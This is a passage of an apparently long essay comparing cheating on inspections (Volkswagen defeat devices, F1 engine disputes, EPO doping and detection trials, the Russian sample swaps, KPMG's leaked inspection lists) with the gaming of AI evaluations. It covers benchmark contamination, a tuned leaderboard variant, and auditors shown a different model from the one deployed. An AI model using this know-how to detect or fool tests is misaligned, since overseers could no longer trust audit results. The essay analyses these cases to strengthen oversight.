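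The dispute over Ferrari's 2019 Formula 1 engine concerned the sensor that measured fuel flow. Engines could burn no more than 100 kilograms of fuel an hour, and the sensor took readings at very short intervals to enforce the limit. Late in the season Red Bull, a rival team, asked the FIA, the sport's governing body, whether a team could lawfully interfere with the readings, and the FIA replied that it could not. After an investigation, the FIA announced a confidential settlement with Ferrari in February 2020. Seven teams protested. The FIA then said it was not fully satisfied that the engine had always operated within the limits, but could not produce unequivocal evidence of a breach. Ferrari maintained that its engine had always been legal. From 2020 the FIA required a second fuel-flow sensor, which made interference harder.

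In 2026, new Formula 1 rules lowered the maximum compression ratio of an engine from 18 to 16 and specified that inspectors would measure it at ambient temperature. The compression ratio is the volume of a cylinder when the piston is at the bottom of its stroke, divided by the volume when it is at the top. A higher ratio gets more work out of the same fuel. In the textbook model of a petrol engine, going from 16 to 18 adds 2 to 3%. Metal parts expand as an engine heats up, and rival manufacturers suspected that Mercedes had designed an engine that measured 16 when cold and ran at a higher ratio when hot. They pointed to the rule that a car must comply at all times during a competition. Mercedes replied that its engine met the limit when measured as the rules specified, and that it had kept the FIA informed.

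The FIA settled the matter shortly before the season by changing the test. It decided to measure the ratio both cold and at 130°C from 1 June 2026, and only at 130°C from 2027. Critics got the test they wanted, but engines that passed the old test could still race for the first months of the season.

If Mercedes did tell the inspectors how its engine worked, its reading of the rule is easier to defend than anything Volkswagen could have argued. Volkswagen signed statements that its cars complied, left the software out of its applications, and lied when regulators asked. Those acts make its software a covert practice, whatever one thinks of the test or of what the emission rules required of a car on the road.

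### Tests that are harder to recognise

Regulators can vary a test so that manufacturers can no longer rely on the published version. A week after the Volkswagen announcement, the EPA and CARB told all carmakers that they would add screening for defeat devices. On 2 November, CARB (2015) wrote to Volkswagen that this testing had produced evidence of a defeat device in its 3.0-litre cars as well. CARB had approved some of those models only that March, after Audi employees assured it that the cars didn't share the problem. The new testing took 38 days to detect a device that certification had missed for eight model years, although by then the regulators had good reason to suspect Volkswagen. Volkswagen denied the finding at first and conceded it on 19 November.

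On-road testing removes the rollers and the fixed speed pattern. European officials had been considering it before the scandal, along with randomly generated laboratory cycles. By then, ICCT (2014) had also combined road data from 15 diesel cars, covering 97 trips and more than 140 hours of driving. The European Union began to require on-road tests for new models in September 2017. It first allowed them to emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit for NOx, and later tightened that allowance. Diesels approved under the new rules have generally emitted much less NOx on the road than their predecessors. But the official trips cover only certain ranges of temperature, altitude and driving style, so a carmaker can design for those conditions and neglect others.

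Remote sensing needs no cooperation from the driver or the manufacturer. A roadside instrument shines a beam of light through the exhaust of a passing car and measures the ratio of pollutants to carbon dioxide, while a camera reads the number plate. The car carries no test equipment and isn't on rollers, so its software has very few signs of a test to detect. A single reading lasts less than a second and may catch a clean car at a bad moment, but averaging many readings solves much of this problem. If readings for one model typically scatter by five times the emissions limit around their true mean, the average of 400 readings will have a standard error of a quarter of the limit (5/√400). A model that emits 15 times the limit would stand out after far fewer readings. Finding the cause takes more work. ICCT (2020) lists unidentified defeat devices among the things that more real-world data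 could reveal, alongside tampering by owners and defects that manufacturers haven't reported.

An investigator can also look inside the product. In *How They Did It*, Contag, Li and colleagues argue that regulators created the opportunity for cheating by using standardised tests and treating the car as a sealed box. They instead analysed the engine control unit's software. According to CarNewsCafe's *International Team Reveals Mechanisms of VW, Fiat Software Emissions Defeat Codes*, they examined some 900 versions and found a potential defeat device in more than 400, spanning eight years. They also reported strong evidence that Bosch, which made the control unit, wrote the code that Volkswagen and Fiat switched on. This method can find a defeat device without triggering it, but the researchers were looking for a trick that Volkswagen had already admitted. A new way of detecting tests might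 have been much harder to spot.

None of these methods would help much if the law only required a car to pass the test. The American ban covers any feature that weakens the emission controls in normal driving, however the feature works, so regulators didn't have to anticipate Volkswagen's software to outlaw it. But such a ban needs exceptions, and manufacturers may argue about them. The European ban has an exception for protecting the engine, and several carmakers relied on it to reduce emission controls in cold or hot weather. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that software that kept the emission controls fully working only between 15 and 33°C was a defeat device. It also held that the exception could not cover a feature that would have to operate for most of the year under normal conditions. The cars remained on the road during the years the courts took to settle this.

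### Published benchmarks and special versions of AI models

AI developers compare their models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. Many are public, so a model trained on text from the internet may have seen the questions and answers before the test. OpenAI disclosed in its technical report on GPT-4 that several benchmarks had inadvertently entered the training data, according to *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* in *Issues in Science and Technology*. A model that would otherwise score 50% on a benchmark will score 65% if it has memorised the answers to 30% of the questions and solves half of the rest (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5). Readers can't tell from the score whether the developer trained on the questions accidentally or deliberately, much as high emissions on the road didn't reveal Volkswagen's intentions.

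Evaluators can keep questions secret or replace them often. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* argues that this is necessary but not enough, because developers will always adapt. It proposes that every major evaluation framework should expire unless someone shows that it still measures what it is meant to. The FIA's repeated changes to its wing tests follow a similar logic. The article goes too far in calling the breakdown of tests inevitable, since a developer can't train on questions it has never seen. But outsiders can't check whether secret questions are any good.

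A developer can also submit a different model from the one it releases. In April 2025 Meta published Llama 4 Maverick, a model that anyone could download, and advertised a score that put it second on LMArena, a public leaderboard. Visitors to LMArena see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the one they prefer. But the score came from an "experimental chat version" that Meta had tuned for conversation and did not release. The downloadable version ranked around thirtieth when LMArena tested it.

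Meta had mentioned the experimental version in its announcement, and said it routinely tried out customised variants. It denied having trained its models on test sets. LMArena replied that Meta's interpretation of its policy did not match what it expected of developers, and that Meta should have been clearer about customising the model to please human voters. LMArena then changed its policy. The episode resembles the Formula 1 disputes more than the Volkswagen case, because Meta had disclosed the difference in the small print and LMArena had not clearly forbidden it. Still, a customer who chose the model for its ranking would have received a different version.

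Singh and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta privately tested 27 variants on LMArena before releasing Llama 4. As with repeated safety tests, publishing only the best result inflates the score. If 27 variants were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, the highest score would on average be about two standard errors above the variant's true value. LMArena defended private testing as a service open to every developer, which answers the charge of favouritism but doesn't make the published score more accurate.

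A safety audit could go wrong in the same way if the auditor examined a cautious version of a model and the developer deployed a different one, so auditors have to check that the two are identical. Outsiders can test public models much as the West Virginia researchers tested cars on the road, by opening an ordinary customer account, questioning the model without saying who they are, and comparing its answers with those in the audit report. The university needed only about $69,000 and three cars, two rented and one from a private owner, to begin exposing Volkswagen, because anyone could obtain the product without asking the manufacturer. Outsiders cannot run such tests on a model that only the AI company's own staff use.

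## When the violation is too faint for the test: evidence from doping control

Volkswagen's cars could switch on their emission controls for a test, but an athlete's body cannot switch to a drug-free state when a tester arrives unannounced to take blood or urine. Doping can still go undetected, because the trace may be too weak for the laboratory to find or may have gone by the time the tester arrives. Researchers have measured how often this happens by giving volunteers a banned drug and then testing them.

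### Detection windows and thresholds

Much of the evidence concerns erythropoietin (EPO), a hormone that makes the body produce more red blood cells, which carry oxygen to the muscles. A manufactured version is used as a medicine. Many professional cyclists, including Lance Armstrong, have confessed that they used it between 1990 and 2010.

A direct test looks for the drug or for what the body turns it into. The *detection window* is the period after use when enough remains for the test to detect. For EPO this window lasts days, but a red blood cell lives for about 120 days, so the athlete keeps the benefit long after the test can detect the drug. If a drug were detectable on 5 days out of 30, and the test never failed on those days, one visit on a random day would have a 17% chance of catching the athlete. Three such visits would have a 42% chance.

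The laboratory must also set a *threshold*, the signal strength it will treat as a positive. The body makes its own EPO, so finding the hormone in urine does not prove doping. Technicians have to judge whether the EPO in the sample differs enough from the natural form. A positive result can bring a ban of two or four years. Sottas, Robinson and colleagues (2011), in *Prevalence of Blood Doping in Samples Collected from Elite Track and Field*, point out that drug tests give priority to protecting innocent athletes, even though this makes the tests less sensitive.

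A simple example illustrates the drawback of that choice. Suppose doping raises a measurement by two standard deviations, and the laboratory flags anything more than three standard deviations above the average for clean athletes. If the measurements follow a bell curve, the laboratory will flag about 16% of doped samples and roughly one clean sample in 740. Lowering the threshold to two standard deviations would catch half of the doped samples but also flag 2.3% of the clean ones. Laboratories tested about 200,000 urine samples for EPO and similar drugs between 2012 and 2017. If all of those had been clean, the lower threshold would have produced about 4,600 false flags.

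### A trial with 48 cyclists

*Sensitivity and specificity of detection methods for erythropoietin doping in cyclists* (Heuberger, van Eenoo and colleagues, 2019) reports a randomised, double-blind, placebo-controlled trial of 48 trained male cyclists who were not subject to anti-doping rules. Half received EPO and half a placebo over eight weeks. Each cyclist provided seven urine samples, which an accredited anti-doping laboratory in Ghent analysed without knowing who had received the drug.

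The laboratory used two urine tests, one that separates proteins mainly by size and one that separates them by electric charge. In both, the manufactured hormone shows up in a different place from the natural one. The researchers also took blood samples to imitate the athlete biological passport, which tracks an athlete's blood values over time.

| | Size-based urine test | Charge-based urine test | Imitation passport |
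|---|---|---|---|
| What the figures count | Urine samples | Urine samples | Riders |
| Sensitivity | 63.8% | 58.6% | 91.3% |
| False-positive rate at first analysis | 4.3% | 6.0% | 0% or 4.2%, depending on the evaluator |
| Samples with no readable result | 5% | 21% | none |

The size-based test caught 81% of users two days after a dose, at least 95% between days three and six, about half after a week, and none by day 13. Its overall sensitivity of 63.8% is an average over the days on which the researchers happened to collect urine, so a testing programme that collected it on other days would get a different figure from the same laboratory.

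Results near the threshold were unstable. The trial ended with a race up Mont Ventoux. Six riders who had tested positive before the race tested negative or gave no readable result about eight hours later. Heuberger and colleagues suggest that exercise changed the concentration of the urine and that an already weak signal disappeared.

The unreadable samples were also informative. Of the 17 that showed no hormone at all in the size-based test, 14 came from riders on EPO. The sensitivity of 63.8% excludes these samples, and counting the 14 as missed would lower it to about 58%. Heuberger and colleagues recommend using an unreadable result to decide whom to test again, though it doesn't prove doping.

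Seven samples from riders on the placebo looked suspicious in the size-based test. A second analysis by the same method cleared all seven. Repetition helped here because the error varied from one run to the next. It couldn't catch samples that the first run had wrongly passed, since laboratories repeat only the suspicious ones. The second analysis included only 14 samples, too few to show how often an innocent athlete would fail both.

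### How the biological passport works

The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA), which oversees testing worldwide, introduced the passport in 2009 to look for the effects of doping instead of the drug itself. Laura Lewis, science director of the US Anti-Doping Agency, explains the procedure in Cyclingnews' *The anti-doping frontier*.

Officials take blood from the same athlete repeatedly, and a laboratory measures values such as haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen, and the share of newly formed red cells. After each sample, WADA's software calculates an upper and a lower limit for the next one. The limits start far apart because they are based at first on what is normal for other people, and they narrow as the athlete's own results accumulate.

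Sottas and colleagues give figures that show why this helps. Among clean white male endurance athletes living at low altitude, haemoglobin averages 146 grams per litre with a standard deviation of 9. Three standard deviations either side of that average gives a range of 119 to 173, so a new athlete could have almost any value without attracting attention. But if his own readings average 140 with a standard deviation of 5, his personal range is 125 to 155. A reading of 160 would stand out for him, although it is ordinary for the group.

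A value outside the limits only prompts an expert to examine the profile. If she finds it suspicious, two more experts examine it. When all three think doping is likely, they write a joint opinion and the athlete may offer an explanation, such as a stay in hospital. If the experts reject the explanation, the case goes to arbitration. Officials can also use an abnormal profile to choose when to take a urine sample. They did this with Asbel Kiprop, a former Olympic 1,500 metres champion, who tested positive for EPO and served a four-year ban.

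The experts are needed because honest athletes' blood changes too. Training at altitude makes the body produce more red cells, while hard racing over many days adds fluid to the blood and dilutes it. When Lewis tested riders at a 2013 stage race in China that climbed above 4,100 metres, she expected altitude to have the stronger effect, but every rider's haemoglobin fell.

### Why trials of the passport disagree

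In the Dutch trial, two evaluators from the Ghent laboratory's passport unit each identified 21 of the 23 riders on EPO (91.3%). This count includes profiles that an evaluator rated only "suspicious". One evaluator rated 14 of the 23 (61%) as positive outright, and the other rated 15 (65%). The researchers had to build their own version of the software because WADA's was not available to them.

In *Current markers of the Athlete Blood Passport do not flag microdose EPO* (2011), Ashenden, Gough and colleagues gave EPO to ten people for up to 12 weeks. This raised the total haemoglobin in their bodies by 10%, about as much as transfusing two bags of blood. The passport software flagged none of the ten while they were receiving the drug. In a later placebo-controlled trial, *EPO and the athlete biological passport* (2022), twelve recreational athletes took larger doses of EPO in a first phase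 and very small doses in a second. The passport produced atypical findings in 49% of the samples from the first phase and the weeks after it, and in 24% of those from the second. The whole placebo group had one atypical finding.

Chance can't explain the gap between the first two results. A method that missed all ten users could still have a true sensitivity as high as about 26%, and a method that caught 21 of 23 could have a true sensitivity as low as about 73%, but these ranges don't overlap.

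The trials measured different things, however. Ashenden and colleagues counted automatic flags, whereas Heuberger and colleagues asked experts to look at whole graphs. An expert who sees several values rise and fall together may become suspicious even if none crosses a limit, and Heuberger and colleagues think this may account for much of the difference. The doses and the periods covered also differed. The 2022 percentages include samples from after each course of EPO, when the blood is returning to normal, while the earlier result covers only the time on the drug.

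The 2022 trial also counted samples, not athletes, and each athlete gives many samples. If each of six samples had an independent 24% chance of an atypical finding, 81% of users would have at least one. But if the same few people accounted for all the findings, most users would never have one. So a passport that misses three-quarters of users' samples could still catch most users, or very few.

None of these volunteers was trying to avoid detection. The Dutch researchers also had clean blood samples from before the first dose and knew when to take the later ones, and no anti-doping agency can count on either. Their 91.3% is probably close to the best result the method can achieve.

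Better markers may make small doses easier to detect. Nikolai Nordsborg's group in Copenhagen gave small amounts of EPO or a placebo to 39 people, at sea level and at altitude, and found two genetic markers in the blood that rose more with the drug than with altitude alone. According to Cyclingnews, WADA is also funding work on estimating how diluted an athlete's blood is, so that the experts can allow for it.

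### How many athletes dope

Between 1% and 2% of the samples that laboratories test for WADA are positive. To find out how much doping the tests miss, researchers working with WADA surveyed athletes in 2011 at the World Championships in Athletics in Daegu, South Korea, and at the Pan-Arab Games in Doha, Qatar, which included more than 20 sports. *Doping in Two Elite Athletics Competitions Assessed by Randomized-Response Surveys* (Ulrich, Pope and colleagues, 2018) reports that an estimated 43.6% of respondents in Daegu and 57.1% in Doha had doped in the past year.

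Athletes who admit to doping risk their careers, so the survey made it impossible to tell who had. *Assessing the Prevalence of Doping Among Elite Athletes* (Ulrich, Cléret and colleagues, 2023) reproduces the wording. A tablet asked each athlete to think of someone whose date of birth they knew, without saying who. If that person was born between the 1st and 10th of a month, the athlete answered a harmless question, whether the birthday fell in the first half of the year. Otherwise, the athlete answered whether they had knowingly broken the doping rules in the past 12 months. The tablet recorded "yes" or "no" but not which question the athlete had answered.

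The researchers could still estimate the doping rate. Of 900 athletes, about 300 should get the birthday question, and about 150 of them will say yes. If 410 athletes say yes in total, about 260 of those answers come from the 600 who got the doping question, which gives a doping rate of about 43%. An individual "yes" doesn't show that an athlete doped, because more than a third of the yes answers are about birthdays.

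The strongest challenge came from people who had worked on the project. In *Hidden figures*, Petróczi, Cruyff and colleagues (2022) published the results of a second survey from the same two events. The survey showed athletes five statements, four about birthdays and one about doping, and asked only how many were true. Its estimates were much lower than the first survey's.

| | Daegu 2011 | Doha 2011 |
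|---|---|---|
| Positive official tests | 0.5% | 3.6% |
| Survey with the birthday question | 43.6% | 57.1% |
| Survey with five statements | 21.2% | 10.6% |
| The same, allowing for miscounting | at least 36.7% | at least 39.9% |

Petróczi and colleagues warn against assuming that a higher figure must be nearer the truth. They estimate that about 32% of the athletes in Daegu did not follow the instructions of the five-statement survey, and suspect that careless or evasive answers distorted both surveys. Ulrich and colleagues reply that the five-statement survey in Doha also covered vitamins and other legal supplements, and put the share of athletes taking them at only 8.6%. The birthday-question survey and other research both put it at around 70%. Ulrich and colleagues think athletes lost count because they had to add up the true statements in their heads. The last row of the table shows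 their corrected estimates.

The supplement result is a serious problem for the lower figures. Careless answers are unlikely to have produced the higher ones. If the true rate in Daegu had been 20%, almost four in five athletes would have had to answer at random to raise the estimate to 43.6%. Random answers pull the estimate towards 50%, so they can't have raised the Doha estimate to 57.1%. But random answering is only one kind of error, and after testing several others, Ulrich and colleagues settled on more cautious minimums of 30% in Daegu and 45% in Doha.

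Other surveys have mostly found less doping. *Doping Prevalence in Sport from Indirect Estimation Models* (Sagoe, Cruyff and colleagues, 2026) combined 34 studies that used protective methods of this kind. It estimates that between 13% and 23% of competitive athletes have ever doped, depending on whether a study covered one sport or several. Several of the researchers also worked on *Hidden figures*, so the estimate is not fully independent of that paper. Many of the studies covered national or local athletes, among whom doping may be less common than at a world championship.

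Blood samples can be used to estimate how common doping is without relying on athletes to admit it. Sottas and colleagues analysed 7,289 samples that athletics officials had collected from 2,737 leading athletes between 2001 and 2009. They compared the spread of blood values with the spread expected if nobody doped. For example, about four in a group of 200 clean male endurance athletes should have haemoglobin above 164 grams per litre. If 30 in a real group of 200 do, then doping or illness must explain most of the excess, even though nobody can say which of the 30 doped or were ill. Using this method, they estimated that 14% of all samples showed blood doping, with estimates for individual countries ranging from 1% to 48%.

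That 14% is a share of samples, and officials tested athletes with odd results more often, so it overstates the share of athletes doping at any one time. But athletes who dope do so for only part of the year, and the method doesn't cover steroids or other drugs that don't change the blood count. The share of athletes who broke the rules at some point in a year could therefore be much higher than 14%.

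Whichever survey is right, the official tests at the world championships in Daegu missed nearly everyone who had doped in the past year, though many of those athletes may have stopped well before the event. *Erythropoiesis-Targeted Doping in Sports* reports that 0.5% of the tests were positive. That is about one positive for every 87 past-year dopers if the birthday-question survey is right, or one for every 42 if the five-statement survey is right. The choice of survey matters much more in Doha, where the official rate of 3.6% amounts to one positive for every 16 dopers on the higher doping estimate and one for every three on the lower.

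### Samples that wait for a better test

Since the 2004 Athens Games, the International Olympic Committee (IOC) has kept athletes' samples so laboratories can retest them with newer methods. The IOC's *Olympic Games Re-Analysis Programme* records that the storage period rose from eight years to ten after the 2016 Rio Games.

Officials carried out 4,800 tests at the 2008 Beijing Games. The IOC later selected 1,053 samples for retesting, which led to 65 cases (IOC, 2017). A round in 2009 produced only five of these, and the other 60 came in 2016, when laboratories had better methods. For the 2012 London Games, laboratories retested 2,727 of about 5,000 samples. The International Testing Agency's *Re-analysis Program Olympic Games London 2012* (2022) reports 73 violations and 31 withdrawn medals. More than 500 of the London retests arose from investigations into Russia's manipulation of its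 anti-doping system.

Most of the London cases involved anabolic steroids. The body breaks steroids down into other substances, some of which stay in the urine much longer than the rest. The test for these long-lasting substances did not exist in 2012. When it arrived, it in effect lengthened the detection window years after the athletes had given their samples.

The retests found violations in 6.2% of the Beijing samples selected and 2.7% of the London ones. Officials chose samples from sports, countries and individuals they considered risky, so these figures are not estimates of how many athletes doped. Weightlifting and athletics account for 64 of the 73 London cases. The lower London figure cannot show that doping had declined, because the agencies retested a much larger share of the London samples and so probably included more low-risk athletes.

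Retesting uses up urine, so the IOC prefers to wait until a new method is ready or the deadline approaches. It also keeps its testing plans secret. According to the ITA (2023), it first retested Rio samples from athletes who were still competing, to catch any who had doped before the 2024 Paris Games, and left the others for 2025. In January 2026 the ITA announced seven new positives, including one from a bronze medallist in weightlifting, and attributed most of them to more sensitive detection of steroid traces, according to an Associated Press report in the Lethbridge Herald (2026). That brought the Rio total to ten, with the programme almost complete, according to the ITA (2026).

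Storing samples for later retesting makes doping riskier. If the test at the Games has a 5% chance of catching an athlete who dopes and a later retest has a 20% chance, her overall chance of being caught is 24% (1 − 0.95 × 0.8). With a gain of 10 and a penalty of 90, as in the earlier example, doping would be worth the risk against the first test alone but not against both. She also can't know in advance how sensitive future tests will be.

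However, a late verdict is a weaker punishment. An athlete who loses a medal after eight years has already had the fame and perhaps the sponsorship, and she may have retired, in which case a ban has little effect on her. The athlete who should have won gets the medal long after the ceremony. The figures show that retesting stored samples catches people, but they don't measure how many others it has deterred.

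### What a clean record is worth

The ITA (2026) reported that, by 1 April 2026, it had not asserted any violation based on samples from that year's Winter Games in Milan and Cortina. The athletes may have been clean, but the samples from London 2012 also looked far cleaner at the time than they did ten years later. For that reason, the ITA is keeping the Milan and Cortina samples for up to ten years.

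How much a negative result should reassure an overseer depends on the probability that the check catches a doper. Suppose she initially believes that 30% of athletes in a group are doping. After a negative result from a check that catches 5% of dopers, she should still put the probability that the athlete is doping at 29%. If the check catches 64%, the probability falls to 13%, and at 91% it falls to about 4%. She also can't infer how common doping is from the positive rate alone, because a rate of 1% could come from a group in which 1% dope and all of them are caught, or from one in which half dope and 2% of those are caught.

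An auditor who has found nothing at an AI developer is in the same position unless someone has measured how often the audit detects real violations. The Dutch researchers could measure this because they knew who had taken the drug. For an audit, someone would have to plant a known violation and see whether the auditor found it. Retesting would also be possible if a developer preserved copies of its models and logs for auditors to examine later with better methods. Someone other than the developer would need to hold those copies, as the ITA does with athletes' samples.

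## When the overseer is compromised

From late 2011, the anti-doping laboratory in Moscow repeatedly found signs of banned drugs in athletes' urine, but its staff hid the results by telling WADA that the samples were clean.

An inspection has several steps, and an insider who controls one of them can undo honest work at the others.

| Step | What someone who controls it can hide |
|---|---|
| Choosing whom to inspect | Violations in places nobody visits, or that the auditee has had time to clean up |
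| Collecting evidence | Violations that a substituted sample or document doesn't show |
| Custody | Evidence that someone destroys or replaces after collection |
| Analysis | A positive result, by recording it as negative |
| Judgement | A known violation, by delaying the case or explaining it away |
| Publication | An adverse finding, by leaving it out of the report |

If each of the six steps had an independent 5% chance of being controlled by someone dishonest, the chance that honest people controlled all six would be only about 74% (0.95⁶). Often one organisation controls several steps. If an AI developer picks the model, runs the safety test on its own computers and writes the summary for the regulator, the regulator can do little except judge the summary.

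### Positive results that the Moscow laboratory erased

In May 2016 Grigory Rodchenkov, the laboratory's former director, told American journalists that he had taken part in a state-run cover-up of doping. WADA appointed Richard McLaren, a Canadian law professor, to investigate, and he published his findings that July and December in *The Independent Person Report* (WADA, 2016).

A laboratory isn't supposed to know whose urine it is testing. If the first screen of a sample is suspicious, the laboratory should run a second analysis to confirm the result. In Moscow, a go-between instead gave the bottle's number to the Russian Anti-Doping Agency (RUSADA) and obtained the athlete's name. The deputy sports minister, Yuri Nagornykh, then replied "save" or "quarantine". After a "save", the staff stopped the analysis, reported a negative result to WADA and falsified the laboratory's database to match.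 McLaren found records of more than 500 positive screens that the laboratory had reported as negative.

Before the 2012 London Olympics, the laboratory also tested athletes on doping programmes to check that the drugs would have left their bodies in time. No Russian athlete tested positive at those Games, although retests had caught 11 by December 2016. Rodchenkov was publishing better methods of detecting steroids in the same period, and he used what he knew to design a mixture of drugs with a very short detection window.

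But a false report left the original urine in storage. Officials divide each athlete's urine between an A bottle and a sealed B bottle. The laboratory opens the A bottle, and normally opens the B bottle only if the A bottle tests positive and the athlete asks for a second analysis. In autumn 2012 WADA asked Moscow to send both bottles of 67 samples to a laboratory in Lausanne. Rodchenkov knew ten of the samples contained banned drugs. He replaced the urine in their A bottles but couldn't open the B bottles, so he sent Lausanne ten pairs whose contents didn't match.

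The scheme survived because those B bottles stayed sealed. If the Lausanne laboratory had opened ten of the 67 at random, it would have had an 83% chance of opening at least one of the dirty ones.

### What the bottles revealed

That request prompted a project to open B bottles without visible damage, and officers of the Federal Security Service (FSB) first managed it in February 2013. The method became essential at the 2014 Winter Olympics in Sochi, where independent observers in the laboratory made simple false reporting too risky. Selected athletes had given clean urine in advance. At night, staff passed bottles through a hole in the wall to a room outside the secure area. An FSB officer took the B bottles away and brought them back open, and staff replaced the urine. Rodchenkov added salt or water to the clean urine so that its density matched the one recorded on the athlete's original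 form.

None of McLaren's witnesses had seen anyone remove a cap, so he looked for physical evidence. A toolmark expert showed that someone could take off a cap and put it back without leaving marks that an untrained eye would notice. But a microscope revealed scratches inside caps from Sochi, including caps from the samples of 12 medallists. Salt levels were impossibly high for a healthy person's urine in six samples and impossibly low in two. Samples from two female ice hockey players contained male DNA.

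Each method missed different things. DNA analysis found nothing wrong in the 19 samples tested from athletes on the protected list. McLaren had expected this, because the conspirators had replaced each athlete's urine with clean urine from the same athlete. Salt levels revealed a swap only when Rodchenkov had adjusted the urine's density too far. The scratches showed that somebody had opened a bottle, but not who had done it or whether the athlete knew.

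The evidence was stronger against the system than against individuals. McLaren identified more than 1,000 athletes who appeared to have taken part in or benefited from the cover-up, but stressed that he hadn't assessed whether the evidence would prove a case against any one of them. In February 2018 the Court of Arbitration for Sport cleared 28 athletes whom the IOC had sanctioned over Sochi, finding the evidence against them insufficient.

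In December 2014, after a German television documentary about Russian doping, WADA told the Moscow laboratory to prepare for a visit to collect its stored samples. (McLaren's second report calls the visit itself unannounced.) The staff destroyed thousands of samples that had passed the 90-day minimum storage period. Recent samples from 37 athletes whom Rodchenkov considered a risk remained, so Nagornykh called in the FSB team known as the "magicians" to swap the urine. McLaren later obtained 26 samples from these athletes. All but one of the caps had scratches, and ten of the samples had DNA mismatches or other inconsistencies. The swap was cruder than in Sochi, probably because the laboratory had had no time to collect clean urine from the right people.

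### Two copies of the same database

McLaren had asked for the laboratory's database but didn't get it. Russia's Investigative Committee, a police agency, had sealed off the laboratory as part of a criminal investigation. In October 2017 a whistleblower gave WADA a copy covering January 2012 to August 2015. It contained apparent positive tests that the laboratory had neither reported nor followed up, as the Biathlon Integrity Unit (2024) recounts in a later doping case.

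WADA then pressed for the official version of the data. According to the Court of Arbitration for Sport's *World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) v. Russian Anti-Doping Agency (RUSADA)* (2020), WADA readmitted RUSADA in September 2018 on condition that RUSADA obtain an authentic copy by the end of the year. WADA's experts copied more than 23 terabytes of data in Moscow in January 2019, after the deadline.

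Investigators compared the two databases and found that positive results in the whistleblower's copy were missing from the official one. A mismatch alone doesn't show which copy is false, since a whistleblower could have invented entries. The experts therefore examined the traces that normal use leaves on a computer, and reported backdated files, deleted backups and missing logs of user commands. Russian officials claimed that the database server had been using three disks constantly. According to the Sports Integrity Initiative (2019), the investigators replied that all the activity on each disk was dated to a single day.

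Someone had also planted messages in the official copy that made it look as if Rodchenkov had extorted money from athletes. The messages supported the Russian claim that he had run a private racket and that no state scheme had existed.

RUSADA attributed the changes to routine operations and an unstable system, and argued that it couldn't be held responsible for people it didn't control. The Court of Arbitration rejected both arguments in December 2020. WADA was a party to the case, but its legal note quotes the award at length. It reports that the panel had no doubt that deliberate manipulation took place both before and during WADA's visit (WADA, 2021). At the time, the laboratory was supposedly a crime scene supervised by an agency that answers to Russia's president. The panel held RUSADA strictly liable, reasoning that otherwise an unscrupulous government could corrupt the system without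 consequences.

The Court of Arbitration for Sport ruled that for two years Russians could enter the Olympics and world championships only as neutral athletes, without their flag or anthem (*CAS Decision in the Arbitration WADA v. RUSADA*, 2020). It also ordered RUSADA to pay a fine of at most $100,000 and $1.27 million towards the cost of the investigation. WADA had asked for four years, but the panel thought this disproportionate. RUSADA (2021) called the findings on manipulation flawed and one-sided but didn't challenge the award.

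The whistleblower's copy exposed the deletions but couldn't restore everything. The panel believed nobody will ever know how many athletes cheated, according to an Associated Press report on CJME.

### Officials who delayed the verdict

A biological passport case depends on officials who are willing to bring it. The sport's international federation has to act on the experts' opinion before an athlete is banned. In athletics, that federation was the International Association of Athletics Federations (IAAF). In September 2020 a Paris court convicted Lamine Diack, who had led the IAAF for 16 years, of corruption for covering up Russian doping cases. It also convicted his son, Papa Massata Diack, and the former head of anti-doping, Gabriel Dollé. The scheme protected 23 Russian athletes, according to The Moscow Times' *Former Athletics Chief Guilty of Russian Doping Corruption* (2024).

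The officials demanded money from athletes with suspicious results. The total was €3.45 million according to Dawn and €3.2 million according to DW's *Ex-head of World Athletics Lamine Diack dies*. The court also found that Diack had accepted Russian money for a presidential campaign in Senegal in exchange for slowing doping cases. It sentenced him to four years in prison, two of them suspended, and fined him €500,000. It acquitted him of money laundering (International Enforcement Law Reporter, *French Court Sentences Diacks to Prison in IAAF Corruption Case*).

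By delaying cases, these officials let athletes who should have been serving bans compete at the London Olympics, with no need to forge a laboratory result. Delay is also hard to recognise as corruption, since honest doping cases can take years. The Irish Times' *From head of the IAAF to a jail-term* traces Diack's exposure to a police raid in November 2015, amid a growing scandal over €450,000 that the marathon runner Liliya Shobukhova had secretly paid. The police could search homes and follow bank transfers, which a sports body's own auditors generally can't.

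### The leaked inspection list

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) checks American audit firms by reviewing a selection of their past audits. According to ThinkAdvisor's *KPMG to Pay $50 Million to SEC for Using Stolen Watchdog Data* (2019), KPMG, one of the four largest accounting firms, cheated on these reviews after doing badly in earlier ones. Senior people at the firm obtained confidential lists of the audits that the board planned to review, then revised the paperwork for those audits.

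The leaks came from board staff who wanted jobs at KPMG (Debevoise, 2019). One person involved had led inspections for the board before becoming a director at KPMG, and she later pleaded guilty (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, *Former PCAOB Inspections Leader And KPMG Executive Director Pleads Guilty*).

A leak of this kind distorts the regulator's inferences about all the other audits. Suppose a firm has done 1,000 audits, 200 of them defective, and the inspectors select 50 at random. They should find about ten defective ones. If the firm sees the list and repairs eight of those ten, the inspectors find two, estimate a defect rate of 4% and conclude that the firm has about 40 defective audits. It still has 192, because the repairs made the sample unrepresentative of the 950 audits that weren't selected.

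In June 2019, KPMG admitted wrongdoing and agreed to pay $50 million in a settlement that also covered staff who had shared answers to internal training exams (SEC, *KPMG Paying $50 Million Penalty for Illicit Use of PCAOB Data*, 2019). The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the board, took into account that the firm had reported the matter itself (SEC Actions, *KPMG Pays $50 Million to Settle PCAOB Case with SEC*, 2019). Prosecutors reported that one participant burned evidence of the 2017 list and gave the firm's lawyers a falsified version (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, *Former PCAOB Inspections Leader And KPMG Executive Director Sentenced*, 2019).

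### Boeing employees who acted for the regulator

Sometimes the law puts the auditee's staff in the role of overseer. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies American aircraft, but Congress has told it to delegate part of that work to manufacturers, whose engineers know the designs best. Boeing's "authorized representatives" were Boeing employees permitted to check on the FAA's behalf that a design met the rules.

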